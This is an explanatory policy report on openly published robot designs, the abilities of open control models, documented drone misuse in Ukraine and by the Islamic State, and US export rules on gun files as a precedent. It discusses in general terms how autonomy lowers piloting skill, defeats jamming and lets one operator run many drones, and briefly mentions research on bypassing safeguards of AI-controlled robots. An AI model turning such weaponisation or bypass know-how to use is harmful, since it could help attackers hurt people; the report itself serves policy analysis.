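# Governing Openly Published Designs for Autonomous Robots and Their Control Models

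## What is published when a robot is open, and what is left to buy or build?

A robot design is open when its makers have published the mechanical files, parts list, assembly guide and software for anyone to use. The robot can be a drone, an arm, or a machine on wheels or legs. For about twenty years, "open robotics" mostly meant shared software, above all ROS, a set of programs that pass messages between a robot's sensors, planners and motors. *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI*, a forum post by the developer of a small wheeled robot called 3we, argues that shared software is no longer enough, because most platforms still keep their hardware closed and a laboratory that cannot rebuild another's robot cannot check the other's results.

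Cheap open hardware has still found buyers. The SO-101 is an open tabletop arm made of printed parts and small servo motors. One vendor had sold more than 5,000 of them by September 2025, according to XLeRobot, a project that mounts two of the arms on a wheeled cart. Popa (2026), in *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates*, reported that Hugging Face, best known for hosting open AI models, had begun taking orders for a small open-source biped, with delivery by Christmas.

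These projects are meant for researchers, students and hobbyists. But anyone who downloads a design can build or alter the robot without the designer's permission, and usually without the designer's knowledge. A government worried about misuse has to decide where it could intervene between the published file and the working robot, and whether doing so would prevent any harm. Both answers depend on what the files contain and what a builder must still get elsewhere.

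### The layers of a release

A walking robot that Hugging Face published on 21 May 2026 includes most of the layers an open release can have. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) puts the cost of parts at around $2,500 and calls the platform experimental. The robot is a biped with no arms yet, but they are on the roadmap.

The most basic published items are the design files, which are digital models (CAD) of each part that a person can view or edit. TechEBlog reports 75 printable files for the torso and legs, which take between 3.5 and 4 kg of plastic filament, and a public CAD model that builders can change before they print. A printer cannot use a CAD model directly, so separate software first divides the shape into thin layers and writes instructions for moving the print head.

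The bill of materials lists what the builder buys. For this robot the main items are twelve actuators (motors combined with gears), a motion sensor, a Raspberry Pi 5 computer and an adaptor that connects the computer to the motors. They are ordinary commercial products, and the release contains no plans for making them.

How much electronic design a project publishes depends on how much its designers did themselves. The LeRobot Humanoid uses bought boards, so its electronics layer is mostly wiring documentation. The 3we developer designed a main controller board, and so also publishes its circuit diagram, its layout and the production files a board factory needs.

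Firmware is the code that runs on the small chips inside motor drivers and sensors, rather than on the main computer. It can, for example, limit how hard a motor pushes. Hugging Face lists tools for setting up the motors in its release, but no motor firmware. The release also includes a program one level above the firmware, which Hugging Face calls the runtime. This program calibrates the robot, reads its joints, sends commands and runs safety checks.

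The simulation model is a description of the robot's masses, joints and motors that a physics simulator can run. It matters because walking robots now mostly learn to walk in simulation, where falls do no damage. Hugging Face also publishes tools that replay recordings from the real robot in the simulator and adjust the simulator to match the robot more closely, though the match is never exact. The 3we developer had advertised moving from simulation to hardware with a one-word change in the code. A reader replied that heat and humidity inside a real robot shift its sensor readings in ways that are impractical to simulate completely, and the developer agreed.

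The importance of training data depends on the task. A simulator generates most of the data a walking robot needs, but an arm that handles objects usually learns from demonstrations, which a person records by steering the arm by hand or by remote control. Hugging Face provides tools for collecting these recordings, and others publish the recordings themselves. For example, Yu and Qiu (2026) released all 400 demonstrations they made for four tasks in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*.

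The top layer is the control model, the software that turns sensor readings into motion. For the LeRobot Humanoid, Hugging Face shows only an early policy that keeps the real robot standing, but it supplies training environments that builders can use to develop a better one.

### Two other humanoids, and the work that remains

Price is a poor guide to how complete a release is. Berkeley Humanoid Lite, from the University of California, Berkeley, costs more than the LeRobot Humanoid but has arms and grippers, and its designers have shown it walking. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives an itemised total of $4,312 at US prices and $3,236 at Chinese prices. Asimov v1, from the Singapore company Menlo Research, is the largest and most expensive of the three. Its code repository offers a kit of unassembled parts at a target price of $15,000, or the files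 for people who would rather source the parts themselves. In mid-2026 the repository still listed the locomotion policy, the model that makes the robot walk, as forthcoming.

| | LeRobot Humanoid | Berkeley Humanoid Lite | Asimov v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Price | about $2,500, parts | $4,312, parts (US) | $15,000, kit (target) |
| Body | legs and torso, 12 actuators | full body, 0.8 m, 16 kg, 22 actuators | full body, 1.2 m, 35 kg, 25 actuators |
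| Custom parts | desktop 3D printer | desktop 3D printer | machined aluminium, printed steel, industrial nylon |
| Control | early standing policy, training environments | code to train and run a walking policy; arms under remote control | onboard software; walking policy pending in mid-2026 |

The missing policy was a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because someone else can supply a layer that one party withholds. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) describes a network that had already made the company's own hardware walk, and Menlo publishes a guide to training and deploying one. An outside developer has meanwhile released *asimov-rgmt-medium*, a policy that makes a simulated Asimov v1 imitate recorded human movements. It completed 75% of the test clips, from 94% of the easy ones to 55% of the hard ones, but nobody had yet validated it on a physical robot. The developer could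 not pass on the human motion recordings, which are licensed only for non-commercial research, and instead published the code that rebuilds the training set from a user's own copy.

Bought components make up most of the cost. In the Berkeley robot, the 22 actuators account for $3,512 of the $4,312 total, and each contains a motor sold for drones. The printed structural parts cost $200. Every printed part fits in a desktop printer with a 20 cm cube of working space, and the designers chose a type of gear that tolerates the coarse surfaces such printers leave. For Asimov v1, however, Menlo's *Assembly Steps* lists leg parts in laser-printed stainless steel, industrially printed nylon and anodised aluminium, which most builders would have to order from a workshop. The kit includes these parts but not the tools or the battery.

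Assembly time varies even more. XLeRobot advertises under four hours for its two-armed cart. Chi and colleagues estimate about three days for their humanoid, once the parts have arrived (usually within a week) and the printer has finished (up to another week). Humanoid.guide lists more than 100 hours as typical for Asimov v1. The first two estimates come from the designers, who know the machines, so a newcomer will probably take longer.

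Documentation also causes delays, because published instructions are often wrong or unfinished at first. According to the change log of Berkeley Humanoid Lite (2025), the team corrected two swapped bearing descriptions a month after release and added a bearing missing from the parts list. It added a wiring diagram in June. Menlo's *Module Kitting*, a page of the Asimov build manual, warns that exact quantities are still to be confirmed, that some pages pair right-side parts with left-side motors, and that the head awaits a redesign. EconoTimes' *RoboParty Opens RP1 Humanoid Designs and Software for Researchers* reported unresolved deployment details in another humanoid release, from October 2026.

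Even correct instructions can leave problems that appear only when the robot runs. Shaw, Liu and colleagues rebuilt XLeRobot to carry its own computer and power supply, for about $1,200, in *Cutting the Cord*. With the original wiring, the computer often shut down when both arms moved at once, because the motors drew more current than the power outlets could deliver. Links printed with standard settings also bent under load, and thicker walls raised the force the arm could bear by 67%. Shaw and colleagues describe such faults as well understood individually but hard to diagnose in combination.

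The last step is to tune the robot. Hugging Face advises builders to calibrate it, test it first at low motor strength and keep a reliable power cutoff at hand before they run a learned controller on it. It also says that the platform suits people already comfortable with motors and wiring. Skill is therefore a barrier for now, though a weaker one for arms than for humanoids, and kits, videos and corrected manuals are steadily lowering it.

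### What the control model does

Three kinds of software go by the name of robot "brain", and they differ in what a person can ask of the machine.

An autopilot is control code that programmers wrote by hand. Many times a second, it compares where the robot is with where it should be and computes a correction. Drone autopilots keep an aircraft level and fly it along a list of map points. The navigation software that Shaw and colleagues put on their cart is the same kind of code. It locates the robot on a stored map, plans a path and converts that path into wheel speeds. Engineers can read such code and predict what it will do, but it handles only situations that somebody has programmed it to handle.

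A locomotion policy is a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation to perform one physical skill, usually walking. The one on the Berkeley robot receives the body's rate of turn, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, its previous output, and the speed the user has requested. It returns a target position for every joint 25 times a second. It receives no camera images and does not represent objects or places, so a person or another program must steer. Such networks are small. The outside policy for Asimov v1 has 3.25 million trained numbers, and the Berkeley one runs on a $129 mini PC.

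A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs robot movements. It is roughly a thousand times larger. Two leading examples, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T from the chipmaker Nvidia, each have about 3 billion trained numbers. Both have open weights, which means anyone can download, run and alter the trained numbers. How well these open versions work matters a good deal, because this is the only one of the three kinds that could let an unskilled owner give a robot a new task in plain words.

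None of these models works on a new robot as downloaded. *PhAIL* (2026), a test in which an arm moves items from one bin to another, found that none of four public models could do the job until the test's operators trained them further on 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of recording. This further training (fine-tuning) is routine for a robotics student, but it requires time, the robot and a person to steer it.

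After fine-tuning, results depend heavily on the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*VLA-REPLICA*, 2026) built a test rig around an SO-101 arm for about $1,050 and trained nine models on 50 demonstrations of each of ten household-style tasks. Averaged over the ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of trials, GR00T in 42% and MolmoAct2, another open model, in 39%. Both π0.5 and GR00T folded a towel every time. No model stacked one block on another in more than a third of trials, and all did badly at pressing a button a given number of times. When the team changed colours, objects and counts to ones absent from the training data, MolmoAct2 did best, at 47%, so the models generalise to some extent.

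In the same experiment, moving the camera on the arm's wrist by 2 cm cut π0.5's success at folding towels from 100% to 40%, and at putting blocks in a box from 47% to zero. But when a newcomer assembled a second, closely matched rig at another site, π0.5 scored 54% there, almost the same as its original score. These results suggest that a fine-tuned model can pass from one owner of an open design to another and keep working, as long as the second owner copies the set-up closely, which standard open hardware makes easier.

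Better hardware and newer models raise success rates somewhat. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven tasks across four types of real robot, with 20 trials per task. GR00T averaged 50.7% and π0.5 36.4%, while LM-X, the model the paper introduces, reached 73.5%. The LM-X result warrants some caution because the model's developers ran the test, although all three models received the same demonstrations. Fitting a battery into place remained hard, and LM-X succeeded in only 40% of those trials.

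Moving through a building is a separate problem from handling objects on a table. In November 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* reported that none of five models showed reliable visual memory and all failed the tests requiring general knowledge of the world. Only GR00T could follow an indirect description, such as "the object to sit on" for a chair. It also navigated on a physical robot after training only in simulation.

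In late 2026, an open model on cheap hardware can carry out short tasks that someone has demonstrated to it, in surroundings that change little, but it often fails. The autopilots and walking policies are more dependable because their tasks are more limited. A person who wants a robot to do something specific and difficult will, for now, get further by steering it remotely, as a human operator did when Chi and colleagues' humanoid solved a Rubik's Cube.

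### The vocabulary of homemade guns

Open robots have little regulatory history, but homemade guns have a long one, mostly in the United States, with its own terms. A digital firearm file is a design file or machine-ready file for a gun or gun part. A 3D printer or milling machine can make the part from a machine-ready file without further conversion. Some rules treat the two kinds of file differently, since a person can study a design file without making anything. A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is a gun made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, usually without a serial number, which leaves police little to trace. The frame or receiver is the one part that US law treats as the firearm itself. Licensed makers must put a serial number on it, while most other parts can be bought as freely as ordinary hardware.

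The regulation of homemade guns is the closest precedent available because the production chain is so similar. Strangers share files online, a builder prints some parts at home and buys the rest from ordinary shops, and no manufacturer is involved who could keep records or refuse a sale. Governments have tried to act at nearly every point of that chain, and courts and researchers have examined some of the results. However, a gun's purpose is clear from the file for a working receiver, so restricting that file mainly affects people who want guns. A robot's purpose is much less clear from its files. Chi and colleagues show their actuators rearranged as a four-legged walker and as a wheeled base, and the same arm can sort snacks or carry something dangerous. Any limit on the design would therefore affect every classroom and laboratory that uses it. A robot also needs a control model and tuning,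 whereas a gun works once its parts fit together. Regulators could consider acting on the control model and tuning too, but the gun record offers no precedent for this.

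## What harm has open robot technology done so far?

Almost all documented violence using open robot technology involves drones. The open component is usually the flight-control software, and most of the hardware is bought from shops. The largest documented user is the Ukrainian military.

Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that openness already lowers barriers for both armies and terrorist groups, but that military use is not necessarily misuse. The distinction matters for policy because a restriction aimed at terrorists would also affect workshops in a country defending itself against invasion.

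### Open autopilots in Ukraine's war

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. The operation, Spider's Web, relied on ArduPilot, a hand-written open autopilot that hobbyists had used for close to twenty years. According to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pilots outside Russia steered the drones over the mobile phone network, which delayed pictures and commands. ArduPilot kept each drone level and on course between commands. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reproduced a comment in which Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, recalled launching it "from my basement 18 years ago". The Council on Foreign Relations is more cautious, writing only that the drones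 may have used open-source autopilots.

Ukraine says more than 40 aircraft were hit. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) relays a US figure of about 20 hit and 10 wrecked. Even by the lower count, the drones did a lot of damage for weapons that cost $600 to $1,000 each.

Most of the other equipment was ordinary. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones were probably adapted commercial FPV (first-person-view) models, which a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. CSIS credits reconnaissance, organisation and logistics more than new technology. Planning took over 18 months, and agents smuggled about 150 drones into Russia. A state capable of that could surely have bought or written another autopilot, so ArduPilot probably saved Ukraine time and money but was not essential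 to the raid.

Open software has probably mattered more in the daily fighting, because so many drones are involved. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight, an open flight-control program, in one-way attack drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that small attack drones cause up to 80% of casualties along the front. Not all of those casualties can be attributed to open software, since some of the drones run closed programs and the rest could have run something else. But Ukrainian engineers told CSIS that open flight and image-recognition software lets them develop new functions faster and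 more cheaply, which matters a lot for expendable drones.

### The Islamic State's drones

The best-documented misuse is the Islamic State's drone programme in Iraq and Syria. State-backed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas had used drones earlier, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. The Islamic State had no state sponsor and turned to commercial drones.

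*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces the rise and fall of the group's drone programme. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By spring 2017 the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. Reported drone sightings then fell to seven in September 2017, as the group weakened overall. Military officials believed the attacks had killed more than a dozen people. Rassler says dozens were injured, which may be too low. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten people a day hurt by drones, which would be at least 140 in two weeks.

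The drones that dropped bombs were mainly commercial quadcopters with simple modifications. The group and its agents bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. In March 2015, for example, one buyer placed twelve orders for the same batch of drone parts with a single company in one day. The orders totaled more than $16,000 and were to be delivered to a Turkish town near the Syrian border.

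The group also built fixed-wing aircraft. An investigator who examined one set of captured drones told Popular Science (*What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones*) that all of them seemed to be homemade, but "homemade" often meant assembled from bought parts. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (2017) analysed 21 documents from the programme, mostly purchase requests and receipts, and found orders for ready-made aeroplane bodies, cameras, radios and small motors. All of this equipment appeared to be available online, and an industry expert told the centre that a "sophisticated high schooler" could assemble it.

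The clearest open element is software. Righetti and Boulanin name QGround, an open program for planning and monitoring drone flights, among the tools the group misused. QGround probably made little difference to the death toll, because the group could have bombed from the air with the software supplied with its drones. Rassler attributes the programme's scale to steady purchasing, captured factories and a central bureaucracy that issued standard forms for each flight.

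Open tools are more prominent in what the group's supporters now teach. Sangwan (2026), in *Modern Warfare*, describes a six-part course, in Arabic and English, that one supporter began publishing in April 2024. It teaches beginners about the types of drone, then how to assemble one and fit it for attack, using standard hardware, open-source tools and some 3D-printed parts. After October 2024 the manuals stopped circulating through public links, and readers had to ask the publisher for them. Sangwan reports no attack resulting from the course. According to a comparison published by the extremism research network GNET, this course and a second series both still dealt with preparation and had not reached the tactics of using a drone.

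The course shows that supporters want to build drones as well as buy them, and that openly available tools make building them easier to teach. It does not show how many readers have built a working drone. Builders of well-documented civilian robots often get stuck, as the previous section described, and the course's readers cannot safely ask for help in most of the places where hobbyists do.

### Plots, printed parts and robots on the ground

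Paterson and Khalil (2026) report in *The ungoverned sky*, published by the Lowy Institute in Australia, that violent plots involving drones have risen sharply outside war zones in the past five years. They list 3D printing, open design files and AI-assisted navigation among the technologies that make drones easier to modify and turn into weapons. That is plausible, but the rise in plots is limited evidence about open designs because the count can include plots that used shop-bought drones and no published files.

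The evidence on printed drone parts is similarly general. Righetti and Boulanin argue that cheap printing has helped a wider range of actors, including militias and terrorist groups, make and modify robots. The Islamic State course included printed parts, so the method has reached extremists, though only as instructions. To measure the harm, investigators would have to record which parts of a recovered drone were printed, whether the files were public, and whether a bought part would have done the same job.

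Much less harm has been documented from robots that do not fly, and most of it is military. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines remotely. The Decoder reports that Ukraine has also captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold.

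There is very little evidence of misuse so far. Rassler cites a 2017 newspaper report whose headline mentions four-wheeled "robot bombs" in a captured Islamic State workshop in Mosul, but that is weak evidence for any conclusion about open designs. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) name commercial four-legged robots as an immediate risk, but they cite no attacks, only research in which people bypassed the safeguards of AI-controlled robots. The case for treating legged robots as a danger therefore rests on laboratory work and forecasts, as does the case for robotic arms.

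This is roughly what one would expect given the state of the machines. A drone can fly quickly over walls and rough ground, and its flight software is mature. An open humanoid is slow to build and may come without a finished walking policy. Righetti and Boulanin similarly argue that someone could misuse either a surgical robot or drone flight software, but that the flight software is easier to misuse directly and can cause harm on a larger scale because drones are mobile.

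### What the same people could have done without open technology

Marginal risk is the harm that a publication adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Estimating it requires asking what the same actor would have used instead. For most drone attacks the alternative is a commercial drone, which is often the better choice for someone with little skill. CSIS reports that Ukrainian soldiers call the Chinese-made DJI Mavic the "iPhone of drones" because it stabilises itself and automates much of the flying. An FPV drone, by contrast, requires constant manual control.

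One clear attraction of a self-built drone for a criminal is that it has no manufacturer to trace or restrict it. Manufacturers can number their drones, require owners to activate them online and program them to stay out of certain areas. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, used serial numbers to work out how the Islamic State had obtained nine captured quadcopters. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition tried to turn the whole city into a no-fly zone for commercial drones. Rassler writes that the Islamic State reportedly found ways around the ban, but doubts whether they worked. With open flight software, no company could impose such a ban. Like a ghost gun, a self-built drone may be no more dangerous than the shop-bought version, but it is harder to trace.

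| Case | Open part | Likely alternative | What openness probably added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's front-line drones | flight and image-recognition software | closed or self-written software | cheaper, faster development across a very large fleet |
| Spider's Web | autopilot | another autopilot | a tested program that copes with delayed commands |
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | flight-planning software | software supplied with commercial drones | little, perhaps some freedom from no-fly zones |
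| Islamic State course, since 2024 | tools for building and setting up a drone | a commercial drone | less traceability; no reported attack |

Righetti and Boulanin would probably find this too relaxed. They argue that any motivated person or group can now make a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought components, whereas nuclear and biological weapons remain out of reach for nearly everyone. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show how much the open designs contribute beyond what shop-bought components already make possible. A design adds little for a lone attacker who needs one drone, and more for an organisation that wants hundreds of cheap machines and has people to build them. So far, mostly armies have done this on a large scale.

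The marginal risk from open designs is low today partly because drones are easy to buy. That risk could also rise without any new publication. If governments made commercial drones harder to buy anonymously, or manufacturers enforced no-fly zones more strictly, the people those measures were meant to stop would have more reason to build their own.

### What a more capable control model changes

A control model that can navigate on its own or follow a target might make a larger difference than the ordinary flight software considered so far, because it could replace some of the people an attack needs. It might do so in three ways, and the evidence for them, nearly all from Ukraine, is uneven.

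The best-supported claim is that autonomy reduces the piloting skill required. In the systems that CSIS studied, a person flies the drone to the area and confirms the target, and software then flies the final approach. Soldiers could learn to use these systems in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying had taken many hours of practice. The strike success rate rose from around 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two drones were often enough for a target that had required eight or nine.

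These numbers come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems, and there was no controlled trial. The improvement is smaller for highly skilled operators, closer to a doubling, because they already succeeded 30–50% of the time without help. A success meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which is enough for a trench but may miss the weak point of a tank. It is still believable that the software helps, because it takes over the hardest part of the flight. Novices, the group that matters for misuse, gain the most.

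The second claim is that an autonomous drone does not need a radio link. Jamming drowns out the signal between pilot and drone, but a drone that has already fixed on its target can continue without that signal. This mechanism is well understood, but AI is only one way to defeat jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail a fibre-optic cable, up from about a fifth. The cable leaves no radio signal to jam, though the drone still needs a pilot, so it is not equivalent to an autonomous one. But anyone who mainly wants to defeat jamming can do so without a control model, which reduces the marginal risk of publishing one.

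The third is that one person can run many machines. In 2025 this was mostly an aspiration, and CSIS found only small experiments with drones that coordinate among themselves. By August 2026, a Ukrainian unit was assigning a whole raid to a single operator, according to Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026). In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described a system already in service for carrying cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding and flies them there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only for the last few minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it is promoting the system and gives no comparison with units that lack it.

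This is good evidence that an army can manage with fewer pilots, but weaker evidence for swarms in the strict sense, meaning drones that divide up a task among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes "swarm" as one of the most overused words of the war, since people apply it to any large attack. A criminal or terrorist might value needing fewer people even more than an army does, because each accomplice could go to the police. That is still conjecture, and a lone plotter would lack the engineers, spare drones and constant feedback from the front that the Ukrainian units have.

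The ministry's system automates the route and leaves the last minutes to a person, while the targeting systems automate only the last minutes. Combining them would leave a pilot very little to do, but in early 2025 nobody had done this reliably. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote both CSIS studies, told Breaking Defense (2025) that "we're very far from killer robots", and found that people still made the decision to strike. The software has since improved and the pressure to use it has grown, so her assessment is a better guide to the harm already done than to the next few years.

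According to her study, Ukrainian companies encrypt the AI software on their drones because an enemy who captures one can copy the hardware within weeks but takes much longer to reproduce protected software. If the companies are right, publishing a capable targeting model would give away more than publishing a frame or a circuit board.

Such models are small and specialised. Ukrainian developers train them on modest sets of images so that they run on cheap chips. In 2024 the military ordered only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the year's production. The large vision-language-action models that worry many people in AI policy have no documented role in the violence described here, and withholding them would not have prevented it. Righetti and Boulanin expect this to change, because a general model that works on many kinds of robot becomes "misuse-ready" as using it takes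 less engineering. For now, retraining such a model for a new robot takes more work than learning to fly a drone.

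## Can export law stop a design from being posted online?

US export law forbids people to post a file on a public website without a licence if a machine can use it to make a working gun or its receiver. No comparable rule covers robots. Published plans for civilian machines normally fall outside US export controls because they are public, and the government settled on an exception for gun files only after nearly seven years of disputes and rule-making. That exception is the closest existing model for a rule on open robot designs, though most of its wording would need rethinking.

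### How an upload becomes an export

US law treats passing information to a foreign person as an export. In a 2013 letter about the Liberator, a printable plastic pistol, the State Department wrote that disclosing technical data to a foreigner, "whether in the United States or abroad, is considered an export", as Popular Science reported in *U.S. State Department Tells Defense Distributed To Take Down 3-D Printed Gun* (2013). Technical data is information needed to design, make or use a controlled item. The department treated an upload as an export to the whole world because anyone in any country can open a public web page.

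Two sets of rules could apply to such a file. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. That list is for items that give the armed forces or intelligence services a critical advantage, and for weapons whose function is inherently military (State Department, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, from shotguns to ordinary commercial products. Sensitive items have entries on the Commerce Control List, each with a code and licence requirements.

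The two departments have treated publication very differently. Under the EAR's published exclusion, the regulations no longer apply to information once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The current version of *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), lists libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples. It also covers a manuscript or dataset that a researcher submits to a journal in the hope of publication, and it does not require anyone to ask permission first. Universities depend on this exclusion. Stony Brook University's guide to the rules, *Publicly Available Information*, lists unrestricted websites alongside textbooks and patents, but warns that the answer depends on which regulations apply.

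Under the ITAR, by contrast, the State Department maintained that people needed its approval before posting controlled data online. Posting the same file could therefore be legal under one department's rules and a crime under the other's, which is why a transfer of responsibility between the two departments led to years of litigation.

### The Liberator case, 2013 to 2021

Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit run by Cody Wilson, began posting gun files for free download in 2012. On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked it to take them down. According to Courthouse News, the department's letter defined technical data to include blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans and instructions. The files listed in the letter included designs for an adapter for using an oil filter as a silencer, a 125 mm anti-tank warhead, and the Liberator pistol.

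Defense Distributed complied with the State Department's letter and asked the department to rule on the files. It eventually got permission to post some that the ITAR did not cover. The Fifth Circuit noted in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) that all the files stayed available on third-party sites such as The Pirate Bay. The letter had restrained only its recipient, an American organisation that the government could identify and punish.

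Defense Distributed then sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, arguing that having to get approval before publishing violated their constitutional rights, including free speech. The case was only about access from abroad. Americans could lawfully make such guns for themselves whatever the court decided. The State Department did not restrict exports of the Ghost Gunner, Defense Distributed's desktop milling machine, or of its manual, but only of the files that direct the machine's cutting.

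A Texas district court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld that refusal in September 2016. The district court had found that the government's interest in keeping weapons data from foreign enemies outweighed the plaintiffs' constitutional interests at that stage. The appeals court found no abuse of discretion and declined to consider whether the plaintiffs were likely to win.

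In April 2018 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month it settled. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), the State Department abandoned its earlier position and agreed to modify the munitions list temporarily, so that the files could be released immediately, and to issue a letter authorising their publication.

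Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Seattle, which blocked the change in the summer of 2018 and set it aside in November 2019. The 2019 ruling, *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington), recounts that the Texas court had earlier linked the spread of such files to a greater risk of armed conflict. The government had won in Texas on that reasoning before it sought to release the same files.

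The government tried again in January 2020, this time through formal rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) brought most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the munitions list under Commerce Department control, on the grounds that they have a large civilian market in hunting and sport. The change was due on 9 March. Three days earlier, at the request of 22 states and the District of Columbia, a Seattle judge blocked the transfer of data and software for making guns with a 3D printer or similar equipment. The guns moved to Commerce on schedule, but the files stayed with the State Department for another fourteen months.

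The states worried about the published exclusion. They argued that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, an article by the gun-control group Everytown. The Bureau had anticipated part of this objection and excepted gun files from that exclusion in its 2020 rule.

On 27 April 2021, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to lift the injunction in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). According to Courthouse News, the majority concluded that courts lack authority to review the rule changes. The decision took effect on 26 May 2021, and from then on anyone who wanted a licence for such files had to apply to Commerce, according to the Federal Register notice *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*.

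Neither appeals court decided whether requiring a licence to post a gun file violates constitutional free-speech rights. The litigation did show that the executive can move a design file on or off the munitions list with little interference from the courts. The State Department still relies on that freedom, and its 2026 rule on gun suppressors cites the statute that bars judicial review of such decisions. A government could probably add robot designs to the list quickly, but the next government could remove them just as fast.

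### What the gun-file exception covers

The exception is in paragraph (c) of the section that contains the exclusion for published material. A public file stays under Commerce's control if it meets all of the following conditions, from the eCFR text as of 13 August 2026.

- It is software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver, under one of four Commerce entries. They cover guns that are neither automatic nor semi-automatic, semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic pistols, and certain parts of semi-automatic guns, including frames.
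- Someone has made it available "by posting on the internet".
- It is in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code". AMF is a format that describes an object's shape to a 3D printer, and G-code is a list of movements for a machine to carry out. Other formats can count too.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or any other equipment that uses the file to make the frame, receiver or gun.

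The last condition is the hardest to interpret. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), the exception covers machine-ready files and any CAD file that software can convert into machine instructions "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation from the operator(s)". Standard printing software usually does this in a few clicks, so the exception probably covers most ready-to-print gun models, but not a drawing that a machinist would still have to adapt. The FAQs are guidance rather than law, and a court might read the regulation more narrowly. A literal reading would control only machine-ready files, since design files need conversion first. Anyone who is unsure can ask the Bureau for an official classification.

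If a file needs an export licence to be posted online, the requirement is close to a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies a policy of denial, its most restrictive, because it regards a public posting as a release to every country, including those under embargo. To rebut that presumption, the poster must know that everyone downloading the file is in the United States or Canada, is a national of one of those countries and is on no prohibited list. Users' own declarations are not enough. Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Posting the file in separate pieces does not avoid the requirement, because the regulations also prohibit evasion.

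The Bureau also departs from the usual rule that anyone may republish published information. A gun file remains controlled no matter how many people have downloaded it, and each person who reposts it needs a separate licence. This gives the government a legal basis to act against later copies, but it still has to find the person responsible and have jurisdiction over them.

Much falls outside the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2020 that people may freely communicate ideas about such files, and that the rule does not regulate transfers between US persons inside the country. The exception does not cover files for barrels, magazines or stocks, because none of these is a frame, a receiver or a complete gun. It also does not cover most shotgun files, because the shotgun entries are not among the four entries it applies to. Emailing a gun file to a foreigner is outside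 this paragraph of the regulations but can require a licence under other provisions.

Later rules have changed the exception's wording only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) moved semi-automatic guns into new entries and added three of the new codes to the exception. Without that addition, the exception would no longer have covered many files for semi-automatic guns. In September 2025, the bureau's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) cancelled most of the 2024 rule as too costly for gun makers. But it kept the new codes, and neither it nor the Commerce Department's July 2026 rule on suppressors amended the part of the regulations that contains the exception.

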